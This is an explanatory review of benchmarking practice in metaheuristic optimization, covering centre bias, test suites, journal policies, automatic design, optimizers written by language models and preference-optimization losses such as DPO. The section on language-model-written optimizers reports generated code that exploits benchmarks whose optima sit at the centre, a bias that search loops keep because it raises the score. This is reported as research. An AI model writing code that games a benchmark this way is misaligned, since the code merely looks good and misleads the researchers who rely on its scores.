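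Although the bias did not make every method useless, it made comparisons on centred functions meaningless, because they could not distinguish the one good method from the one that was close to random. According to Brno University of Technology, Kůdela recognised the problem as a systematic error after seeing two earlier papers that pointed it out in particular algorithms.

A more recent study shows how much the choice of test functions can affect a ranking. Ambrosini (2026), in *Hybrid metaheuristics for architectural design optimization under small evaluation and wall-clock budgets*, tested optimizers for architects, who can often run only about a thousand building simulations. Shifting and rotating the test functions reversed the rank of Harris hawks optimization. Rotation makes the variables depend on one another, so the shift may not explain the whole reversal, but Kůdela had also found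 a ratio of about 162,000 for this algorithm.

Researchers kept using the grey wolf optimizer after 2019, and some tried to repair it. In *A greedy non-hierarchical grey wolf optimizer for real-world optimization* (2021), Akbari, Rahimnejad and Gadsden replaced the three leaders with three randomly chosen members of the population and let a solution move only if the move improved it. Their version beat the original on 13 of 14 functions from a 2005 competition, most of them by a wide margin.

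However, their formulas still multiply the leader's position by a random number, which causes the dependence on zero. They also used the defective original as their baseline. On the competition's shifted sphere function, with 300,000 evaluations, they reduced the average error from about 2,030 to 0.645. L-SHADE solved Kůdela's shifted sphere function to within 10⁻⁸ with a sixth as many evaluations. The two functions have different shifts, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that the repaired algorithm was still weak.

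### What a pass or a failure means

The threshold of 10 is arbitrary, but the main result hardly depends on it. Raising it to 100 would reduce the number of flagged methods from 47 to 41, and lowering it to 7 would add only two methods, with ratios of 7.9 and 8.4.

Individual ratios are less stable. The whale algorithm's ratio was about 1,870 in Kůdela's test, which used 30 variables, but only 15 when Xu and colleagues used five variables and fewer evaluations. The largest ratios also depend on the rule that counts any error below 10⁻⁸ as 10⁻⁸. With a floor of 10⁻⁴, the Runge Kutta optimizer's ratio on Rastrigin's function would fall from 3 billion to about 300,000. So a ratio of a million is not good evidence of a worse fault than a ratio of a thousand.

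A verdict also applies to a particular program, which may differ from the published algorithm. In one trial by Xu and colleagues on a shifted sphere function, the grey wolf optimizer had an error of 0.001 in one library and 6,500 in another. In the salp swarm algorithm, a mistake in the published rule makes the leader always add the random term, while the released code adds it half the time and subtracts it the other half. Still, Xu and colleagues flagged nearly half of 330 human-designed algorithms from two libraries, so the overall finding does not depend on one set of programs.

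The test misses some dependence on location. A memetic algorithm in Kůdela's list had a ratio of 0.0017, so its error was about 600 times smaller after the shift. That is a large change for two problems of similar difficulty, but the test flags only programs that get worse. Another detector, the BIAS toolbox, runs a program on an objective function with purely random values and checks whether its final solutions are spread evenly over the region. It flags PSO and the moth-flame and antlion algorithms, all of which pass Kůdela's test. An uneven spread can come from a tendency to end at the edges, which is no advantage on centred functions.

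The shift-ratio test doesn't measure whether an algorithm is new. The moth-flame, firefly, bat and antlion algorithms, in which Camacho-Villalón and colleagues found no new idea, all pass it, as do harmony search and cuckoo search. Kůdela advises against using most of these too, because they are so similar to older methods. That advice is based on the analyses of their formulas, not on the shift-ratio test.

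## Reforms of testing and publishing, and what they achieved (1995 to 2026)

Public competitions have used shifted test functions, which expose centre bias, since 2005. The earliest methods that Kůdela flagged appeared seven years later. Complaints about how optimization researchers tested their methods began even before 2005, and from the mid-1990s reformers tried to change how researchers tested algorithms and what kinds of paper journals accepted.

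### Races and controlled experiments

*Testing Heuristics* (Hooker, 1995) compared most experimental studies of heuristics to track meets. An author enters a new algorithm in a race on standard problems, publishes it if it wins and discards it if it loses. Hooker called this competitive testing and thought it suitable for developing software but not for research. The competing programs differ in many ways, so a race can show which one is faster but not why.

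Hooker's alternative, scientific testing, uses controlled experiments that change one thing at a time. The main example is the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes every statement in a list true. The four statements "x₁ or x₂", "x₁ or not x₂", "not x₁ or x₂" and "not x₁ or not x₂" cannot all be true. Setting x₁ to true makes the first two true but leaves "x₂" and "not x₂", which contradict each other, and setting x₁ to false leaves the same contradiction. With hundreds of variables, the time a program needs depends heavily on its branching rule, the rule for choosing which variable to set next.

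A good branching rule might work because it leaves statements that are likely to be satisfiable, or because it simplifies the remaining statements as much as possible. Researchers built mathematical models of both explanations and tested their predictions using plain programs, so that other features would not hide the effect of the rule. The results refuted the first explanation and agreed with the second. Other published programs were faster, but a speed comparison could not have explained why some branching rules work well, as this study did.

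Hooker also doubted that a competition between algorithms could be fair. Researchers adjust their own programs until they do well on the standard problems, and nobody can say how much they would have to adjust a rival's program to match that effort.

### The CEC and BBOB test problems

Shared test problems made contests between algorithms fairer but did not end them. In 2005 the IEEE Congress on Evolutionary Computation (CEC) held a competition on 25 functions with fixed rules, including a limit of 10,000 evaluations per variable. Researchers who choose their own functions may favour their own algorithm, even unintentionally. LaTorre and colleagues point out that they also usually have to run the competing methods themselves, because nobody else has published results under the same conditions.

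Besides shifting the best point away from the centre, the designers rotated many functions. Rotation removes a different shortcut. The function x² + 100y² is separable, which means that a program can find the best value of each variable without considering the other. Starting from (1, 1), it can set x to 0, then y to 0, and be finished. Rotating the function by 45 degrees gives

((x + y)² + 100(x − y)²) / 2

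which has the same shape, but the best value of x now depends on y. From (1, 1), the best x is 0.98, and the best y after that is 0.96. Each step gains only 2%, so a program that changes one variable at a time needs about 230 steps to bring both down to 0.01.

In 2009 another group of researchers introduced a set of 24 functions called the Black-Box Optimization Benchmarking (BBOB) problems. They also introduced COCO, a software platform that runs an algorithm on these functions and plots its results beside earlier ones. Each function comes in many versions with different shifts and rotations. A companion set adds random noise to the objective values, as in many practical measurements.

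The CEC rules fix the budget and compare the errors that remain when it runs out. COCO fixes a series of target errors and counts the evaluations that an algorithm needs to reach each one. These counts are easier to interpret, because needing half as many evaluations halves the work of the search, whereas reducing an error from 0.01 to 0.001 may matter a great deal or not at all. Because some runs never reach the target, COCO calculates the expected running time by dividing the evaluations used in all runs by the number of successful runs. If two runs succeed after 400 and 600 evaluations and a third stops after 2,000 without reaching the target, the expected running time is 3,000 / 2 = 1,500 evaluations.

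A performance profile, which Elizabeth Dolan and Jorge Moré introduced in 2002, summarises running times over many problems. For each problem, one divides an algorithm's running time by that of the fastest algorithm in the comparison. The profile ρ(τ) is the share of problems on which this ratio is at most τ. Suppose algorithms A and B need these numbers of evaluations to reach a target:

| Problem | A | B | Ratio for A | Ratio for B |
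|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 300 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 200 | 400 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 900 | 600 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 4 | Never reaches it | 5,000 | None | 1 |

At τ = 1, both profiles are at 50% because each algorithm is fastest on two problems. At τ = 1.5, A has 75% and B still has 50%. At τ = 3, B has 100% and A still has 75%, because A never solves problem 4. So A is usually quick and B is more reliable, a difference that a single average would not show.

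The ratios depend on the other algorithms in the comparison, so a mediocre algorithm can have an excellent profile if its competitors are slow. COCO avoids this by plotting the share of targets reached against the number of evaluations instead of a ratio. In the example, A solves half of the problems within 300 evaluations and B solves a quarter. Adding a third algorithm would not change either figure.

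### Equal tuning, current baselines and statistical tests

Even on a good set of problems, a comparison can mislead if authors choose weak competitors. In their 2020 guidelines, LaTorre and colleagues ask authors to stop comparing new methods with classic algorithms that newer ones have clearly outperformed. They recommend including the best methods known for the chosen problems, methods similar to the new one, and, if the new algorithm modifies an older one, the original.

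Their guidelines also address tuning. If an author tunes a new algorithm for the test problems but runs its competitors with settings chosen for other problems, the new algorithm has an unfair advantage. Ideally, the author would tune them all, but LaTorre and colleagues concede that this may be impractical. They expect standard problems to reduce the risk, because every inventor has then worked under the same conditions. But one inventor may have spent a month adjusting settings and another an afternoon. Giving every algorithm the same tuning budget, such as 1,000 trial runs, would address this more directly.

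They illustrate their advice with SHADE-ILS, an algorithm of their own for problems with many variables. It combines differential evolution with local search. On 15 functions from a 2013 CEC set, its average rank was 1.60, compared with 2.07, 3.07 and 3.27 for three competitors. Because luck could explain such differences, they calculated a p-value for each comparison, the probability of a difference at least this large between two equally good algorithms. Three comparisons give luck three chances, so they applied Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 3, the next by 2 and the largest by 1:

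| Competitor | p-value | Multiplied by | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHDELS, an earlier version | 0.0015 | 3 | 0.0046 |
| DECCG, a reference method | 0.0084 | 2 | 0.0167 |
| MOS-CEC2013, a competition winner | 0.0479 | 1 | 0.0479 |

All three are below the usual limit of 0.05, but the advantage over the strongest competitor only just passes.

LaTorre and colleagues then ran an ablation on the two differences between IHDELS and SHADE-ILS, which are the form of differential evolution and the rule for restarting the search. On one function, IHDELS had an error of 31,800. Changing only the differential evolution reduced the error to 244, changing only the restart rule reduced it to 83.5, and changing both reduced it to 74.1. The new form of differential evolution therefore added little on this function once the restart rule had been changed. SHADE-ILS, which has both changes, was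 the best of the four versions on 12 of the 15 functions.

Even successful algorithms can contain parts that do not help. L-SHADE-EpSin, which adds several features to L-SHADE, was among the best entries in a 2016 CEC competition, but a later analysis found that only one of those features improved the results significantly. That feature sets the factor that multiplies the differences between solutions to start at 0.5 during the first half of the search.

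*Benchmarking in Optimization*, a broader guide published by Thomas Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues in 2020, covers eight topics, from clearly stated goals to reproducibility. Its emphasis on goals resembles Hooker's distinction, since a test meant to explain an algorithm needs different problems from one meant to help an engineer choose a program.

### Overfitting the test problems

Standard test problems can also mislead a field that relies on them for too long. Hooker described how this happens even when researchers are honest. A problem typically enters the literature in a paper about an algorithm that solves it well, so problems that suit existing algorithms are more likely to become standard. Algorithms with different strengths then score poorly on them, and their inventors are less likely to publish.

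Repeated tuning causes a similar problem. Suppose an author tests 20 variants of an algorithm, all as good as the baseline, on 25 functions. If each function is effectively a coin toss, each variant has a 2% chance of winning on at least 18 of them. If the variants' results are independent, there is about a 35% chance that at least one of the 20 does so. The author could publish that variant as a clear improvement, but on 25 new functions it would win on only about half.

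To counter this, CEC organisers have repeatedly issued new sets of functions, and BBOB uses many versions of each function so that an algorithm can't benefit from a fixed location of the best point. Neither measure fully solves the problem, because an algorithm can still fit the shapes of the 24 BBOB functions, and researchers can tune for each new CEC set after its release. A stricter safeguard is to tune on one group of problems and report results only on another. LaTorre and colleagues also recommend simpler algorithms, partly because these are less likely to overfit.

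Artificial test functions may also not resemble the problems people need to solve. *The Paradox of Success in Evolutionary and Bioinspired Optimization* (Molina, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025) describes a questionnaire that identified noise, constraints and unknown best values as important features of real problems. Artificial functions often lack them. Two newer test sets contain nearly 50 varied problems intended to show how algorithms perform in practice. Kůdela has proposed a public collection of such problems, with trusted programs and the results of running them.

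The choice of test problems matters because rankings can change completely from one set to another. LaTorre and colleagues cite a comparison on classic functions in which cuckoo search and differential evolution did best and the artificial bee colony did worst. The artificial bee colony came first in a comparison on a different problem.

### Journal policies and the open letter

Editors could enforce some of these standards directly. The Journal of Heuristics' 2015 *Policies on Heuristic Search* allow authors to use a metaphor to stimulate their own ideas but require them to describe the method in metaphor-free language. The policies criticize the use of metaphors as decoration, calling them "cheap and easy to come by." Authors must also split the method into components, measure what each contributes and relate each to earlier procedures. The policies adopt Hooker's principles of testing,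 require authors to tune only on a training set, and state that the journal finds no value in reports that one procedure beat another unless they explain why.

The policy soon failed when, in August 2016, the journal published an article that introduced a method called "Flying elephants". Manuel Laguna, by then the journal's editor, explained in *Editor's Note on the MIC 2013 Special Issue* (2016) that the guest editors had not known about the policy. But Laguna considered the work solid. The method generalised an existing technique called hyperbolic smoothing and performed well on five classes of problem. Laguna thought the journal would probably have accepted the article as an ordinary submission, after asking the authors to remove the elephant metaphor.

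A ban on ridiculous names would therefore have excluded a useful paper that a policy based on content could have kept. The case also shows that a policy works only if the people choosing the papers know about it.

The journal *Swarm Intelligence* published its own instructions, written by Dorigo, in November 2016, and *ACM Transactions on Evolutionary Learning and Optimization* had a similar statement by 2021. Campelo and Aranha also name *Evolutionary Computation* and *4OR* among the journals that warn authors to describe their contributions in standard terms. *Evolutionary Computation* also addressed testing through its *Special issue at ECJ* (2021), which invited studies of how reproducible the field's results were and evidence on practices that might improve them.

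In November 2021 the critics appealed to every editor in the field. Aranha, Camacho Villalón and colleagues (2021), in *Metaphor-based metaheuristics, a call for action*, asked journals to reject new metaphor-based algorithms unless their authors:

- present the method in standard optimization terminology;
- show that it brings useful and new concepts to the field;
- give a sound scientific reason for using the metaphor;
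- compare it fairly with state-of-the-art methods, following current practice in benchmarking.

More than 90 people signed the letter, including its eight lead authors. The signatories included Glover and two of the three inventors of the first ant algorithm, as well as Nikolaus Hansen, a developer of the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES). The inventors of harmony search, the grey wolf optimizer and cuckoo search did not sign.

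The second and fourth conditions matter most. Harmony search would fail the second even if it were described in standard terms. The third is harder to justify on its own, since an algorithm with a new and useful idea is no worse for having been inspired by a poor analogy. Its inventor could also technically meet the condition by leaving the analogy out.

Some later restrictions were narrower. The journal Computation discouraged submissions proposing any new algorithm, with or without a metaphor, for a special issue on applications of evolutionary computation that closed in October 2023. This covered more kinds of papers than the letter did, but it applied to only one issue and did not ban them.

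### What changed in testing

Molina and colleagues wrote in 2025 that statistical validation had become standard practice in the metaheuristics literature. But they also reported that many authors still tested on functions they chose themselves and did not compare their algorithms with the best existing methods.

Kůdela's results support the second observation. Most of the study's methods from 2019 to 2022 had centre bias, although shifted functions had been freely available for well over a decade. Inventors who had compared results on centred and shifted functions would probably have noticed the difference. Some may have used shifted functions without comparing the two, so the results do not show how many inventors ignored the better test problems.

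Progress may have been uneven partly because a statistical test takes little work and rarely changes a paper's main result, while a stronger baseline can turn a win into a loss. A test also can't correct a weak comparison. If a new algorithm beats an obsolete one on centred functions, a small p-value shows only that the win is unlikely to be luck.

Molina and colleagues see a more encouraging sign in a review of over a hundred recent studies, 65% of which improved established algorithms. They take this as a shift away from new analogies. The figure is weak evidence that metaphors are losing their appeal, because the review selected studies with terms such as "new", "hybrid" or "improved optimization" in their titles, and two of these terms favour modifications of existing methods. The improved algorithms may also be based on metaphors themselves, as the grey wolf optimizer is.

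Competition winners have relied heavily on evolution strategies and differential evolution, which researchers had been refining for decades. A version of CMA-ES with restarts, an evolution strategy that uses covariance matrix adaptation, had the best overall results in the 2005 CEC competition. L-SHADE, a form of differential evolution, won in 2014. An algorithm named after butterflies won in 2017, but it also used covariance matrix adaptation.

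On larger problems, combinations of known methods also did well. MOS-SOCO2011, which combines differential evolution with an existing local search, had the best overall results among the algorithms in a journal's special issue on such problems. Of 19 functions with 1,000 variables each, it solved 14 to the maximum precision, compared with one for differential evolution alone and four for the local search alone. Because the inventors had tested the parts separately, they could claim that the combination was useful without presenting it as a new natural process.

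These results do not prove that every metaphor-based algorithm is weaker, because specialists in differential evolution may be more likely to enter competitions. A direct comparison by Ma and colleagues provides better evidence. In it, 10 of 11 newer algorithms did worse than strong methods from 2017.

### What changed in publishing

According to the open letter, stricter policies were driving authors to other journals, including journals about the subject of the metaphor. For example, a paper on an algorithm based on the mating of bats might be submitted to a journal on bats. Aranha and colleagues wrote that editors usually recognise such a paper as out of scope, but some get through, for instance when editors choose reviewers from the paper's reference list or the authors' recommendations.

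Some authors may have moved to applied journals because of the policies, but the preference for those journals is older. The grey wolf optimizer appeared in *Advances in Engineering Software* in 2014, a year before the *Journal of Heuristics* announced its rules. Campelo and Aranha's figures on where new algorithms appeared combine all the years from 2000 to 2020, so they cannot show whether publication patterns changed after 2015.

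The older preference does help explain why the policies had little effect on the total. The five journals that Campelo and Aranha name specialise in optimization and related methods, while most of the leading outlets for new metaphors were applied journals. Even if all five had enforced their rules perfectly, authors would have had many other places to publish. Campelo and Aranha expected change to be slow because groups that regularly publish new metaphors had become well established in applied journals.

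In 2026 Camacho-Villalón and colleagues concluded that the letter had not been enough to stop the steady growth in the number of new metaphor-based algorithms. All three were among the letter's lead authors, so they had little reason to understate its success. The number might have grown even faster without the policies. The three researchers no longer rely mainly on persuading editors, and argue that researchers should let software assemble and test metaheuristics instead of designing them by hand.

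## Automatic design and optimizers written by language models (2011 to 2026)

According to Camacho-Villalón and colleagues, automatic design needs a library of components, a template that sets the rules for combining them, and a configuration tool that searches for a good combination. PSO-X, for example, is a library for particle swarm optimization. Its template is a generalized form of the standard velocity formula, with an optional random disturbance. Eleven modules specify the details, and their 58 options come from more than 25 years of research.

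Camacho Villalon, Stützle and Dorigo (2023) argued that automatic design could make new metaphor-based algorithms obsolete. They have a stake in automatic design, since Stützle helped develop the configuration tool irace and all three have built a component library.

### How irace searches for a good combination

The manual for irace from the R Project cites a technical report of 2011 as an early description of the tool. irace holds races between candidate settings. Suppose it has drawn four versions of PSO, which differ in the inertia weight ω and in whether a particle learns from two neighbours (a ring) or from the whole swarm. It runs all four on one training problem at a time and ranks them, with 1 as the best:

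| Version | Ranks on five problems | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| A: ω = 0.7, ring | 1, 2, 1, 1, 2 | 7 |
| B: ω = 0.6, ring | 2, 1, 2, 3, 1 | 9 |
| C: ω = 0.9, whole swarm | 3, 3, 4, 2, 3 | 15 |
| D: ω = 0.2, whole swarm | 4, 4, 3, 4, 4 | 19 |

If the versions were equally good, each sum would be around 12.5. The Friedman test checks whether the sums differ by more than luck would explain. For k versions and n problems, it computes

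12 / (n × k × (k + 1)) × (sum of the squared rank sums) − 3 × n × (k + 1)

which here is 0.12 × 716 − 75 = 10.9. The usual limit for four versions is 7.8, so the differences are significant. A follow-up comparison shows that C and D are worse than A, and irace drops them. B stays in the race because its gap of 2 could easily be luck.

irace then draws new versions that resemble the survivors, in this case mostly rings with ω near 0.65, and starts another race. It continues until it has used up its budget of runs. Poor versions cost little, since C and D took only five runs each. *The irace package*, a 2016 article on the tool, adds a safeguard against lucky newcomers, which ensures that the versions irace returns are also the ones it has tested on the most problems.

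A tool like irace makes it practical to give every competing method the same tuning budget. But irace can only select configurations by how well they perform on its training problems.

### What the component libraries have shown

Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle (2025), in *METAFOR*, used irace with a library of more than 100 components from PSO, differential evolution, CMA-ES and local search. irace built 14 algorithms, with a budget of 10,000 to 50,000 runs for each, and the researchers added three more with default settings. They tested the algorithms on 50 functions, with 50 runs on each. In 50 dimensions they compared 15 of the 17, including these:

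| Algorithm | Tuning runs | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Best hybrid (PSO and CMA-ES) | 30,000 | 5.48 |
| Best tuned CMA-ES | 10,000 | 5.70 |
| Best tuned differential evolution | 10,000 | 9.04 |
| Best tuned PSO | 30,000 | 10.00 |
| Default PSO | None | 13.36 |
| Default differential evolution | None | 14.62 |

The ranks are only a rough guide. On the ten most complex functions, they rise in exactly the order of the columns in the published table, probably because ties went to whichever algorithm was listed first.

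The hybrid was not significantly better than the 2005 version of CMA-ES with restarts, run with default settings. An author who compared the hybrid only with default PSO and default differential evolution could still report a large and statistically significant improvement. Tuning and hybridising did help on larger problems. In 100 dimensions, default CMA-ES ranked behind its tuned versions and all the hybrids.

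METAFOR also has a component that makes particles ignore their own best positions. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues included it so that users could replicate the grey wolf, moth-flame and whale algorithms and test them systematically. The critics' earlier comparisons of formulas lacked ablations, which this component makes easier to run.

A library can also show which parts of a method matter. Camacho-Villalón, Nikolikj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Modules and Their Interactions in the PSO-X Framework*, ran 1,424 versions of PSO on the 25 functions from 2005 and calculated how much of the variation in performance came from each module. For example, suppose one inertia rule gives errors of 10 and 12 with two neighbourhoods, and another rule gives 20 and 22 with the same two. The variance of the four errors is 26, of which the inertia rule accounts for 25 (96%) and the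 neighbourhood for 1 (4%).

The most important module was the random matrix that scales or rotates a particle's step on most functions, and the inertia rule on a few. The acceleration coefficients, the neighbourhood structure and the choice of which neighbours influence a particle made a marginal difference, although researchers had studied all three extensively. Using three shared leaders, as the grey wolf optimizer does, is also a choice about which solutions influence the others, so it may matter little too, but PSO-X does not include that exact option.

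### LLaMEA: a language model in place of the library

A component library is limited to the parts that experts have put in it. van Stein and Bäck (2024), in *LLaMEA*, had language models write the whole optimizer instead:

1. A prompt asks the model for a "novel" metaheuristic in Python and a name for it. The prompt includes a simple random search as an example.
2. The system runs the code on the 24 BBOB functions in five dimensions and computes a score. Code that crashes scores 0.
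3. A second prompt contains the code and score of the best algorithm so far and the names and scores of all the earlier ones. It tells the model to "either refine or redesign" the algorithm.
4. If the new algorithm scores at least as well, it becomes the best so far, and the system returns to step 3.

This is the simplest evolution strategy, with one parent and one offspring, except that a language model makes the changes. In another variant, the newest algorithm always replaces its parent.

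The score rewards both speed and accuracy. At each evaluation, an error of 100 or more counts as 0 and an error of 10⁻⁸ or less as 1, with equal credit for each tenfold reduction in between. The final score is the average over the run. A program whose error is 1 for the first half of its evaluations (0.2 each) and 10⁻⁸ for the second half (1 each) scores 0.6.

van Stein and Bäck used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and made 4,500 requests in all. Of the resulting programs, 843 failed to run. Several of the others beat CMA-ES and differential evolution in five dimensions, and they were competitive in 10 and 20 dimensions, which the loop had not used. The baselines included a version of CMA-ES that was the best of more than 52,000 variants for these functions and this budget. However, the final tests used the same 24 functions as the search, so some of the advantage may not carry over to other problems.

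*In-the-loop Hyper-Parameter Optimization for LLM-Based Automated Design of Heuristics* (2024) added automatic tuning of the numerical settings to the loop. Researchers have also used language models in a similar way to find new formulas for training on human preferences.

Such a loop automates the kind of race Hooker criticised in 1995 and runs it thousands of times. In *From Performance to Understanding*, van Stein, Kononova and Bäck (2025) make a similar criticism of their own field, writing that current systems rarely show why a generated algorithm works or which of its components matter, and that studies often lack ablations. They want each round of the search to include an analysis of which components improved the score.

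### More names, produced faster

Automatic design makes names less necessary, since a list of components and settings identifies an algorithm exactly. LLaMEA, however, requires a new name for every program. Most of the names combine generic words such as "adaptive" and "evolution", but some contain "harmony" or "firework", which come from existing metaphor-based algorithms. Van Stein and Bäck checked names by hand and found that they almost always matched the code. Readers can at least tell from a name like "dynamic firework optimizer with enhanced local search" which older method to compare the algorithm with.

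Other researchers have used language models to invent metaphors. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Model to Generate a Novel Metaheuristic Algorithm*, asked ChatGPT-3.5 for a new animal-inspired algorithm that differed from genetic algorithms, evolution strategies, differential evolution and PSO. It produced "zoological search optimization", with a "prey-predator" rule and a "social flocking" rule:

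x(t+1) = x(t) + α · (b − x(t)) + β · R

x(t+1) = x(t) + α · (c − x(t)) + β · R

Here b is the best solution, c is the average of the population and R is a normally distributed random vector. In one version Zhong and colleagues tested, α and β are both 1, so the old position cancels out, leaving b + R and c + R. The second formula averages the whole population and adds a normal random step. These are the recombination and mutation steps of an evolution strategy, one of the methods the model had been prompted to avoid.

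Zhong and colleagues cite the 2021 open letter against metaphor-based algorithms, but only for its complaint about poor testing. They tested their own algorithm more thoroughly than many inventors do, on shifted and rotated CEC functions and six engineering problems, against 20 competitors including CMA-ES. But they designed four strategies for setting their algorithm's α and β, while they ran the competitors with the settings suggested in earlier papers. They concluded that using language models to design metaphor-based algorithms is "hopeful".

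One such paper shows that a language model can now produce the metaphor, the formulas and a list of supposed differences from older methods from a short prompt, but it does not show how common the practice is. By 2026, automatic design had not yet made new metaphor-based algorithms obsolete.

### Centre bias in optimizers written by language models

Three of the four inventors of zoological search later studied whether language models also reproduce the flaws of human-designed algorithms. In November 2026 Xu and colleagues applied the shift-ratio test for centre bias to 329 published optimizers written by language models and 330 designed by people. They tested 17 of the machine-written ones separately because those were meant for very small budgets, and the test flagged two. These are the results for the rest, leaving out tests that gave no valid result:

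| | Written by language models | Designed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in 5 dimensions | 6 of 312 (1.9%) | 149 of 325 (45.8%) |
| Flagged in 10 dimensions | 5 of 276 (1.8%) | 154 of 324 (47.5%) |

The difference is far too large to be luck, but the two collections were selected differently. Of the 329 machine-written optimizers, 319 were chosen as the best of a whole run by their benchmark results. Most of those benchmarks place the best point away from the centre, so a program biased towards the centre gains little. The human-designed algorithms came from two software libraries, with default settings, and had not been selected this way. Xu and colleagues therefore say that the comparison describes these collections, not language models and people in general.

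To test whether the benchmark makes the difference, they ran LLaMEA 40 times with Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a small open model. Each run produced 200 candidates and scored them on 12 functions in five dimensions. In 20 runs, the best point was at or near the centre. In the other 20, the best point moved to a new random place each time a candidate ran. Both sets of runs used the same prompts.

In ten dimensions, the test flagged 5 of the 20 final algorithms from centred training and none of the 20 from shifted training. If the training made no difference, the chance that all five would be in the centred group is 2.4%, and the chance that all five would be in the same group is 4.7%. Xu and colleagues also made the comparison in five dimensions, where the test flagged 3 of 20 against 0 of 19. Holm's correction for the two comparisons doubles the ten-dimensional p-value from 0.047 to 0.094, which is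 above the usual limit of 0.05.

Another reason they call the result exploratory is that they had planned the comparison but not the number of runs. After five runs per group showed no clear difference, they extended both groups to 20. Looking at the data before deciding whether to continue makes a small p-value more likely to occur by chance, and Holm's correction does not account for this.

The history of each run suggests how the bias survived. Xu and colleagues tested every algorithm that had been the best so far at some point, 497 in total:

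| | Centred training | Shifted training |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which a biased algorithm took the lead | 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Of these, runs that ended with a biased algorithm | 5 of 6 | 0 of 3 |

The model wrote biased code under both kinds of training, perhaps because it had learned from biased human-designed algorithms. With shifted functions, better programs replaced the biased ones within a few generations. With centred functions, the bias raised the score, so the search usually kept it. This explanation fits the low rate among the published optimizers, but it rests on only nine runs. The runs also do not show how often the model proposes biased code, because the 497 algorithms include only those that took the lead. A cleaner test would score the same set of candidates on both benchmarks.

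Xu and colleagues also looked for the code that caused the bias in ten algorithms, and in each one a single change removed the flag. One was a version of PSO that limited velocity to 5 in a region from −5 to 5. A particle at the edge, moving inward at full speed, landed exactly on 0. Lowering the limit to 4.7 reduced the shift ratio from 986 to 1.7, with no detectable loss on shifted functions. In another algorithm, the language model had created rows of zeros for new solutions and never filled them in, so those solutions were at the centre.

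Not every flagged feature was a fault. One flagged program was a CMA-ES that started at the centre of the search region, which is sensible when the best solution could be anywhere in the region. Starting it at a random point removed the flag, but its score on shifted functions fell from 0.50 to 0.23.

Xu and colleagues recommend training on randomly shifted functions and reporting a shifted score for every new algorithm. They also advise against dropping the problems on which an algorithm "cheats". Researchers on an earlier project noticed that one generated optimizer exploited two BBOB functions whose best points lay near the centre, and they excluded both functions from their results.

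## Named methods for training on human preferences (2017 to 2026)

Alignment researchers have also produced new methods faster than anyone has compared them, especially for preference optimization, which trains a language model on judgments of which of two answers is better. Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, analysed 33 such methods. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, put 51 training algorithms into one software package. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) probably made the largest chart of the area, in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. Judging by the numbering of its references, the chart seems to cover almost 170 works, though not all of them introduce a method.

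Most of the names are acronyms, and few of the methods rely on a metaphor. But a method's derivation can mislead readers in much the same way as a metaphor, because derivations that start from different theories can end in the same formula.

### From human comparisons to the DPO loss

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) goes back to a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People then compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. If the reward model scores one answer 2 and another 1, the usual formula gives a probability of σ(2 − 1) = 0.73 that people prefer the first, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher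 rewards, minus a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes an early study by Anthropic in which RLHF lowered small models' scores on standard language tests but raised the scores of models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters.

In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. They used the fact that if a language model is the best possible one for some reward and penalty, its probabilities reveal the reward. An answer's reward equals β times the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt, so developers can train the language model on the comparisons directly. For each comparison, they minimize

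L = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x) ) − log( π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x) ) ] )

- x is the prompt, y₁ is the answer that people preferred and y₂ is the one they rejected.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x.
- π₀(y|x) is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this training.
- β sets how strongly the training holds the model near the reference model.
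- σ is the function defined above, and log is the natural logarithm.

The product of β and the bracket is called the margin. At the start of training, the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes log 2 − log ½ = 1.39. With β = 0.1, the margin is then 0.139 and the loss falls to 0.626.

### What the successors changed

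Most of the later methods keep the comparison and change one or two other parts. *InSPO* (2025), itself a new variant, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describe the main ones:

| Method | What it changed | Intended benefit |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | Replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one | Less overfitting to noisy comparisons |
| KTO | Learns from single answers marked good or bad | No need for pairs |
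| CPO | Scores answers by their probability alone and adds a supervised term | Better-calibrated probabilities |
| ORPO | Compares odds, p/(1 − p), and merges this stage with SFT | No reference model to keep in memory |
| SimPO | Averages the log-probability over an answer's length and sets a target for the gap | No reference model, less pull toward long answers |

Some successors now have their own successors. SimPO's two settings, β and the target γ, are hard to choose. *ξ-DPO* (2026) analyses why and replaces them with a single setting that developers can calculate from the data.

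### One margin, several loss functions

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) breaks some of these methods into their components, as component-based analysis did for the wolf and whale algorithms. It shows that DPO, IPO and SLiC (a method from the same year as DPO) compute the same margin, m, and pass it through different convex functions. The functions come from older work on classification, where a program learns to sort examples into two groups.

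| Method | Function | Loss at m = 0.5 | Slope at m = 0.5 | Loss at m = 2 | Slope at m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Logistic: log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) | 0.474 | −0.378 | 0.127 | −0.119 |
| IPO | Squared: (m − 1)² | 0.25 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| SLiC | Hinge: max(0, 1 − m) | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

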